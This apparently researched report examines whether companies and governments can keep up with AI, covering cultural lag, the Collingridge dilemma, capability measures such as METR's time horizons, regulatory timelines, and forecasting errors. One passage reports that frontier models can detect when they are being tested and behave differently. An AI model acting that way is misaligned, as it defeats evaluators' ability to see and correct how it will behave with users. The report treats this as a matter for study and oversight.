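# How competition in AI affects the decisions of companies and governments, and whether institutions can keep up

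## The claim that institutions lag behind technology, and where it comes from

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate and buy it, make lasting decisions about a technology whose abilities change within months. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, dropped a promise to pause work on new models whenever their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Firstpost quoted a statement that gave "heightened competition" and weak regulation as the reasons. In August 2026 its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen safeguards.

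Both decisions bear on the common claim that AI is developing faster than institutions' ability to make good decisions about it. An institution is an organisation or body of rules through which people make lasting collective decisions, such as a company, an agency, a legislature or a standards body.

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its framework, first published in September 2023, as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must apply stricter safeguards. An example is knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in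 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A pause commitment goes further than requiring stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next threshold. No law enforces these voluntary commitments, although California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks.

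### The idea of lag

The claim that institutions lag behind technology is about a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag. He distinguished material things, such as machines and factories, from the laws, customs and policies people use to adjust to them. He argued that in modern societies the material things usually change first, and the old rules stay in force for some years afterwards, even though they fit badly. Ogburn thought a society with a great deal of foresight might adapt in advance, but he expected the rules to change later in most cases.

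Ogburn's main test was compensation for accidents at work. Before factories, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been careless. Machinery made accidents common, but the courts allowed employers three defences: the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, the worker was partly to blame, or a fellow worker had caused the harm. Ogburn thought a new rule was needed from somewhere between 1850 and 1870. By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. At the death rate of the 1910s, roughly one per thousand a year, about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. Apart from a few narrow schemes, no state had a compensation law in force before 1910. By 1915, 22 states had one, and by 1921, 42 did. Ogburn counted to 1915, which makes the lag 45 to 65 years.

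The end of that interval is on record, but its beginning has to be inferred, because no event in 1850 or 1870 marked when a compensation law became due. Ogburn inferred it from figures for coal, railways and employment, together with a judgement that industry could have borne the cost. Anyone who reports a lag needs an argument for when it began, and critics have attacked the hypothesis on this point, among others. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds faults in its measurement, its account of causes and its choice of cases. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes its long popularity to the fact that it let social scientists take sides on public questions while still appearing to measure something. The objection is fair, but it does not refute the accident figures.

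Ogburn's data also show that Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s. These countries were industrialising too, so the pace of mechanisation can hardly explain why the United States took decades longer. American institutions must account for much of the difference. Courts struck down the early laws of Maryland, Montana and New York, for instance, as unconstitutional.

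### From lag to a pacing problem

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard for legislators to act as early as Ogburn's account suggests they should have. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, firms and users have built around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his short version of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". More research at the start would not fully remove the dilemma because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and work them into social and economic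 life.

Many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but leave out his advice for dealing with it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, addresses this omission. Collingridge argued that if nobody can foresee the harms, decision makers should favour choices they can later undo. They should also keep several technical options available so as not to depend on any one of them, and try to manage how a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large units that need specialised and costly infrastructure.

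Lawyers now use a version of the claim called the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) developed it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, which grew from a project at Arizona State University. Gary Marchant, a law professor there, later summarized it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

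Marchant added to Ogburn's account by arguing that lawmakers write rules as if the world will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are themselves getting slower. One of his examples is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law against any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts stopped them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

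The case is a good one, but the evidence for the general claim is lopsided. Marchant had counts for technology, such as the growth in internet hosts from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008, but for law he had expert opinions and examples that he himself called anecdotal. Internet hosts and statutes have no common unit, so it is hard to evaluate the best-known formula for the problem, the writer Larry Downes's claim that technology changes exponentially while "social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes Downes and objects that worry about pacing rests partly on technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society from outside. People fund, design and buy the technology, and some of them work in the institutions that are said to be lagging.

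Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, makes a more useful objection. The image of a race treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress. What actually happens is that a new technology lets people do something they could not do before, and this can cause four different kinds of legal trouble:

- The new conduct may need a law of its own.
- Nobody may know how the existing law applies to it, as when lawyers wondered whether a court could admit a computer print-out as evidence.
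- An existing rule may catch too much or too little.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Many inventions cause none of these problems. The electric can opener, for example, required no change in the law. When the only problem is uncertainty, a court may be able to resolve it without a new statute. The lack of a law about a technology is therefore weak evidence that the law has failed.

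Regulators also wait on purpose. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is excessive and unreasonable, because some delay is justified. A rule written too early can stifle a useful product or waste effort on one that fails. A rule for AI can seem both too late and too early. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* says that rules take years while the technology transforms in months, and notes that the European Union needed over three years to pass its AI Act. It also warns that the Act may be premature and could lock institutions into a path that AI does not follow. Both criticisms may be correct, which fits Collingridge's argument that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and that the technology is hard to change once they are clear.

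### What "wisdom" can mean

Another line of writing compares the growth of technical power with the growth of wisdom. An early source, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), described "a race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends" and warned that more knowledge without a matching increase in wisdom would bring more sorrow. The physicist Max Tegmark applied the image of a race to newer technologies in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016). He observes that people have usually learned to manage inventions from their mistakes, as when seat belts and driving schools followed the car. He thinks this method is too dangerous for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, because there might be no second attempt. The argument depends on how bad the first mistake would be, since trial and error is still a good way to learn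 when mistakes are small and people can repair them.

Russell had earlier defined wisdom, in *The Scientific Outlook*, as "a right conception of the ends of life". That may well be what wisdom is, but no one could use it to assess a regulator. A more modest definition has four parts, each of which an outsider can check. A wise institution notices a relevant change while there is still time to act on it. It takes into account the harm its choices do to other people. (Ogburn thought compensation laws came late partly because only one class risked injury, while the decision belonged to everybody.) It keeps its promises as long as they make sense, and when it abandons one, it can explain what changed. It also corrects its errors, which is much easier if it has followed Collingridge and kept its decisions reversible. An institution could do all four in the service of a bad goal, because the definition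 is limited to what evidence can bear on.

Much the same standard applies to a single decision. Decision quality is how well people decided given what they could have known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. It depends on whether they looked for evidence, considered the harm to others and left room to correct a mistake. Suppose a company releases a model without checking whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers. That is a bad decision even if, by chance, nobody tries. By contrast, a second company might spend two months on that check, find nothing, and keep the means to withdraw the model. If it then suffers an attack by a method no expert had thought of, it still decided well. Separating the quality of a decision from its outcome matters most for rare, severe harms, because careless decisions can go on for years without an accident.

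### Three claims that evidence can test

When people say that institutions cannot keep up with AI, they are usually making three claims at once, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

Testing the claim that **institutions respond more slowly than the technology changes** requires knowing when a capability appeared, when a company or agency noticed it, when it decided what to do, when the decision took effect, and how far the technology moved in the meantime. Responses that arrived before the next generation of models would count against the claim. So would rules that were in force before the harm they address, existing law that already covered the new conduct, or a deliberate delay that produced a better rule. Without this information, a slow legislative timetable is weak evidence for the claim.

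**Competition pushes developers and governments to move faster than they would choose to alone.** Tegmark borrows an explanation from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Incentives can lead everyone into a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although all would gain by changing together. When rivals each lower their standards because the others might, the result is a race to the bottom. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what a company would have done without rivals. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether developers take less care as a competitor closes in, what happened in other industries, and what decision makers wrote at the time. If a developer with a long lead hurried just as much, ambition or investors' demands would explain its haste better than rivalry.

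Rivals may also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic hoped for such a "race to the top", and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. OpenAI's pause in August also fits poorly with the simplest form of the claim. The company called for shared safety standards across the field but said it would "act unilaterally in the meantime", in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

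Much of the evidence for or against the claim that safety promises weaken under competitive pressure is in published documents. Anyone can compare successive versions of a safety framework, and Anthropic's list shows four taking effect between February and May 2026. Frequent revision is not necessarily weakening, however, and some revisions may add duties. If a company kept a promise at a real disadvantage to itself while a rival pulled ahead, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Cases in which a company abandons a promise and gives its reasons are harder to judge. If the reason is a competitor, the claim gains support. If the company has learned that the promise was badly designed, dropping it may be a sensible correction. Anthropic gave both kinds of reasons in February.

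The test is even less clear when a commitment includes a competitor clause, a term that makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. A company that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause has kept its word, even though the safeguard is weaker. A company's conduct is also harder to check than the wording of its commitments. To check conduct, the public depends on what the company discloses or on external evaluators (outside organisations that test its models or review its safety practices).

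## How fast AI capability grows and how long institutions take to respond

Finding out whether institutions respond more slowly than AI changes requires measuring both speeds. This is fairly easy for laws, because the dates when they are proposed and take effect are on record. AI capability has no agreed unit, and the most cited measures track different things.

### Measuring capability

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve relating success to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather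 than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. On METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks, the estimate since 2023 was 165.3 days, so a change in the test can look like a change in how fast the technology is improving.

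METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can grade them. The people who set the human times had little background on each task, like new employees, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 12 hours of an experienced engineer's work. The estimates are also noisy. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee gives the confidence interval for its horizon as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

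METR wrote in January that it was working on harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Ten months is more than two doublings at the rate METR has measured, so METR has also had trouble keeping up with AI. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

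The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single Capabilities Index. The index covers a wider range of skills than METR's tasks, but its points, like IQ points, have no natural unit, so it can show that progress sped up but not that capability doubled. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four metrics and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. On the fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, progress followed one straight line throughout. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration reflects what developers chose to train for.

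A third measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives results from one test on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the most recent of these models.

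*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain of METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to write code and solve problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A sevenfold speedup in loss therefore does not mean that capability now grows seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 137, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates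 that among downloadable models with the same loss, index scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models. The slow line before 2026 therefore understates how much models were improving, so the bend in the curve looks sharper than the change in capability.

People also disagree about why the bend happened. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and gives automation a smaller role. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. If that is right, the steep line shows the company catching up and may not last. Pachocki thinks AI's own contributions to pretraining research could conceivably produce another burst as soon as 2027.

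Better evidence for a general acceleration comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributes, with great uncertainty, roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they could help competitors.

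### How long laws and standards take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about 40 months later. Most of its duties start later. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. The EU has since moved that date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The rules for hiring software are now due to apply nearly 80 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

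Counting from April 2021 is a little unfair to the EU, however, because the Commission's original text had no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the matter urgent. The first of these duties took effect 32 months after that release. This is still slow, but lawmakers did revise the proposal as AI changed.

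In the United States, a federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and responds to them before it issues the final version. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. None of these rules concerned AI. A president can also act within a day by executive order, as happened in 2026.

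States can also be quicker. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, about 12 months after the bill was introduced. But its sponsor had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counted from the earlier bill, the process took 23 months.

Technical standards take at least as long to produce as most laws. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and other estimates run to four or five. Slow standards also affect the law, because legislators often leave the details to standards bodies, as the EU did in the AI Act.

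A government can respond to AI in months rather than years, as China did with generative AI. Its internet regulator published draft rules on 11 April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The regulator could build on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and it called the new ones interim measures, which made them easier to revise. It also relaxed the draft's requirement that AI output be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final rules instead required effective steps to make output more accurate. The speed of the response does not show how well the rules work.

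### How much capability grows during the delay

If capability doubles every T months and a rule takes D months to come into force, capability doubles D/T times in that period, growing by a factor of 2^(D/T). The AI Act took 40 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months, which gives 5.7 doublings and a factor of about 53. The January 2026 estimate of 4.3 months gives a factor of about 630. A doubling time of four months would give ten doublings and a factor of 1,024.

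| Rule | D (months) | T = 7 | T = 4.3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to force | 40 | 53 | 630 | 1,024 |
| US federal rule, average of 16 | 48 | 116 | 2,300 | 4,096 |
| US workplace safety standard, average | 84 | 4,096 | 760,000 | 2.1 million |

The last row shows why the formula should be used with caution. If a model can do a one-hour task today, growth by a factor of 2.1 million would let it do a task that takes a person about a thousand years of full-time work. Nobody knows what such a task would be or how to test for it. The factor is also extremely sensitive to the doubling time T, because halving T squares it. If Anthropic's doubled pace carried over to METR's time horizons, which METR has not shown, the figure for the AI Act would rise from 630 to about 400,000.

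The formula fits past growth reasonably well. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 35 months apart, the time horizon grew 180-fold, from four minutes to 12 hours. The formula gives 32-fold growth for a doubling time of seven months and about 280-fold for 4.3 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 means the true growth could be anywhere from 75-fold to 990-fold. Any claim that AI became "a thousand times more capable" while legislators prepared a law is more precise than the data allow.

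The factor also doesn't measure harm. A model whose horizon grows from one second to ten minutes has improved 600-fold and may still be unable to do anything dangerous. A much smaller improvement could matter far more if it gives a model the ability to break into a hospital's network. Harm also depends on who can use the model, how good the defences are and whether the law already forbids the conduct. Some rules, such as a ban on social scoring, remain just as sound as the software improves.

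A rule based on a technical threshold can quickly become outdated. California's law counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, and many took far less. Most new models from a leading developer were therefore below the threshold within a year of the law coming into force. The legislature partly foresaw this and provided for a yearly review of the definitions. This is better evidence of lag than any factor in the table because it shows that the technology has undermined a specific premise of the law.

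### Whether adoption matters more than capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of institutions should be compared with how fast AI is put to use, rather than how fast its capabilities grow. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but only as fast as people and organisations could adopt them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and ways of working that were based on steam power. On this view, a new AI capability has little effect on society until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them, so institutions have more time to respond than METR's curve suggests.

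Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials take years.

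The figures on adoption mostly support them. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 8% of European firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Adoption therefore doubled about every 18 months, roughly a quarter of the pace of METR's time horizons. For 2026, *AI #193*, a November issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes remarks by insiders. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond puts adoption among the 500 largest American companies at only about 50%, with very low spending. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, still occasionally meets very large firms that do not use coding agents. These are impressions rather than survey results, but the same issue also reports that Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years.

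Even companies that use AI heavily seem to get less from it than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Their tasks are messier than METR's, and the ones AI completes reliably are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extending METR's curve would predict. Five months at one company is limited evidence, but neither company can be short of good models or people who know how to use them.

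The objection is weaker where a few users are enough to cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hardly anyone has adopted the model, because OpenAI limited it to approved security customers. But if a criminal group had a model that good, low AI use among European firms would not protect anybody. Restricting one company's model also helps only until others catch up, and *AI #193* reports that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could compromise Firefox too.

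AI research is another exception, because AI developers are the first to use their own models. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's own use of AI has already doubled the speed at which its models improve on well-defined tasks. Kapoor and colleagues reply that progress has been rapid where success is easy to verify and much weaker on open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR had a similar experience with the tests its models designed. Both results are good reason to doubt that AI will soon run research without people, but they do not contradict the finding about Anthropic, since AI can speed up research that still requires people.

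Kapoor and his co-authors expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they do not claim that slow adoption makes advanced AI safe. They want much more effort to go into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. Their argument is strongest for effects that arrive through ordinary business, such as changes in jobs, medicine or hiring. If few employers use AI to screen applicants, the EU's 16-month delay to its rules on hiring software may do limited damage. For cyberattacks, the delay that matters is between the first attacker getting access to a capable model and defenders fixing the flaws it can find.

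Institutions also slow the adoption of AI. One large European logistics company told Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, that it could not use AI because of German works councils, which give employees a say in changes at work. Clinical trials and professional licensing have a similar effect. Some of these constraints protect people, while others mainly preserve habits, and Kapoor and colleagues would like to reform many of them. But anyone who counts on slow adoption to give regulators time is assuming that these constraints will hold, even when a company's competitors have found a way around them.

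## Why institutions are slow to notice, decide and act

To respond to a new risk, an institution must notice it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and enforce it. It can lose time at any stage, for different reasons. The risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon is a useful example to follow through these stages, because experts raised it early, legislators have written rules about it and researchers have tested parts of it in a laboratory.

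### Noticing

A developer's own staff are usually the first who can see a new capability. They know what data went into the model, what safety problems came up and how it performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this information stays inside the company, which may also be using models more capable than any it sells. Outsiders can seldom afford to repeat the work. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

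Even a company that invites inspectors in may keep most of the evidence private, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its research. The terms, set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did let METR disclose that the company had redacted material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He may be right, but legislators then have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

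Full disclosure would not guarantee that inspectors can assess a frontier model either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, and a trained statistician could assess it if the company had to disclose it. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so an inspector with complete access may still not see how they will behave for users.

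Without inside knowledge, governments lean on expert opinion, and experts have often expected too little of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

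| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four results are a small sample, and they probably share a cause. However, the forecasters were not sceptical about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

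Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in biology. Most of the 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level.

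Experience has not fully corrected the habit. In spring 2026 another panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had even closed. Specialists in measuring AI can be surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

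But in a 2025 laboratory trial, experts overestimated how much AI would help novices. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. If the groups were about equal in size, only four people with AI and five without it completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about the stronger models released since.

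Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do lab work. A government that consulted them could have underestimated or overestimated the risk. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of position an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

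Several developers faced the dilemma in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. The trial suggests that models of that period helped novices less than many feared, but that doesn't make the precaution a bad decision, because the developers could not have known the result and could relax the safeguards later.

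### Deciding

Once officials accept that a risk may be real, a proposal has to get past every person or body that can block it. Political scientists call these veto points, and they include committees, the chambers of a legislature, a president or governor, and the courts. A bill with an independent 80% chance at each of five veto points has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of passing them all. Real approvals are not independent, since sponsors negotiate with likely opponents in advance, but that negotiation also takes time.

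California's first frontier AI bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, including biological attacks, and to submit to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Legislators softened the bill and both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

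Newsom said he objected to the bill's design, and outsiders cannot tell how much the lobbying contributed. Companies have an advantage in such disputes because they can estimate what a rule will cost them and pay people to argue against it, while the future victims of an epidemic do not know who they are. Public consultation is meant to bring in more views, but it also adds months and gives well-staffed companies another chance to object.

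Governments can skip most of this process when a single office has the power to act. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable model on a Tuesday. By Friday the US government had suspended foreign nationals' access to it on national security grounds, which forced the company to take it offline, though access later resumed. McIntosh observes in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help* that most universities could not have said that Friday which courses and assessments relied on the model. The government acted fast enough to keep up with the technology, but three days left little time to find out who would be harmed.

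### Carrying out

A rule about biological risk achieves little unless somebody can test models for that risk. Britain and the United States announced public institutes to do this kind of testing in November 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In March 2024 the US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million. That August, about ten months after its launch, the American institute reached agreements for early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In June 2025 a new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities.

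Agencies also struggle to hire, because few people can do the technical work and AI developers want them too. In 2025 the general pay scale for American civil servants topped out at $195,200, and Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. These are high salaries for government, but a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much, partly in shares. An agency with a mandate and a budget may therefore still wait months for someone who can run the tests.

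A simpler problem in ordinary organisations is that decisions about AI do not reach the people they concern. McIntosh cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 staff in American higher education by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology, in which 94% used AI tools for work and 46% knew of no policy governing that use. The latter figure was 38% among executive leaders, who would normally approve such a policy. In many cases the institution had no policy, and in others it had one but had told too few people.

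### Enforcing

A rule can take effect before anyone has the power to punish violations. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which cover biological risks from the most capable models, took effect in August 2025. The European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. The extra year gave companies time to adjust, but a developer that ignored its duties faced no immediate penalty.

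Courts add further delay. In May 2022 Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million. The American company had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search tool. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. Two years later a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back, so almost three and a half years after the fine it was still undecided whether Clearview had to pay.

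Rost finds much stronger enforcement at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, and the FDA can later order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. There is no close equivalent to these controls for frontier models. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk was acceptable. The FDA also has an easier task, because most devices do one narrow job that its reviewers can still assess. Rost acknowledges that six cases, rated by one person, cannot show whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the models are so capable or because the institutions are poorly designed.

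### How waiting changes the options

These delays do more harm because of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology becomes harder to change by the time its harms are known. Before training a model, a developer can remove dangerous biology texts from the data, and researchers have shown that such filtering can keep the model from acquiring the knowledge. But nobody can demonstrate that the model is dangerous, because it does not exist yet. Evidence starts to accumulate after release, but by then customers have built the model into their products, and changing it disrupts their work. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer can no longer recall the model. A government that needs three years to notice and decide therefore has worse options than it had at the start.

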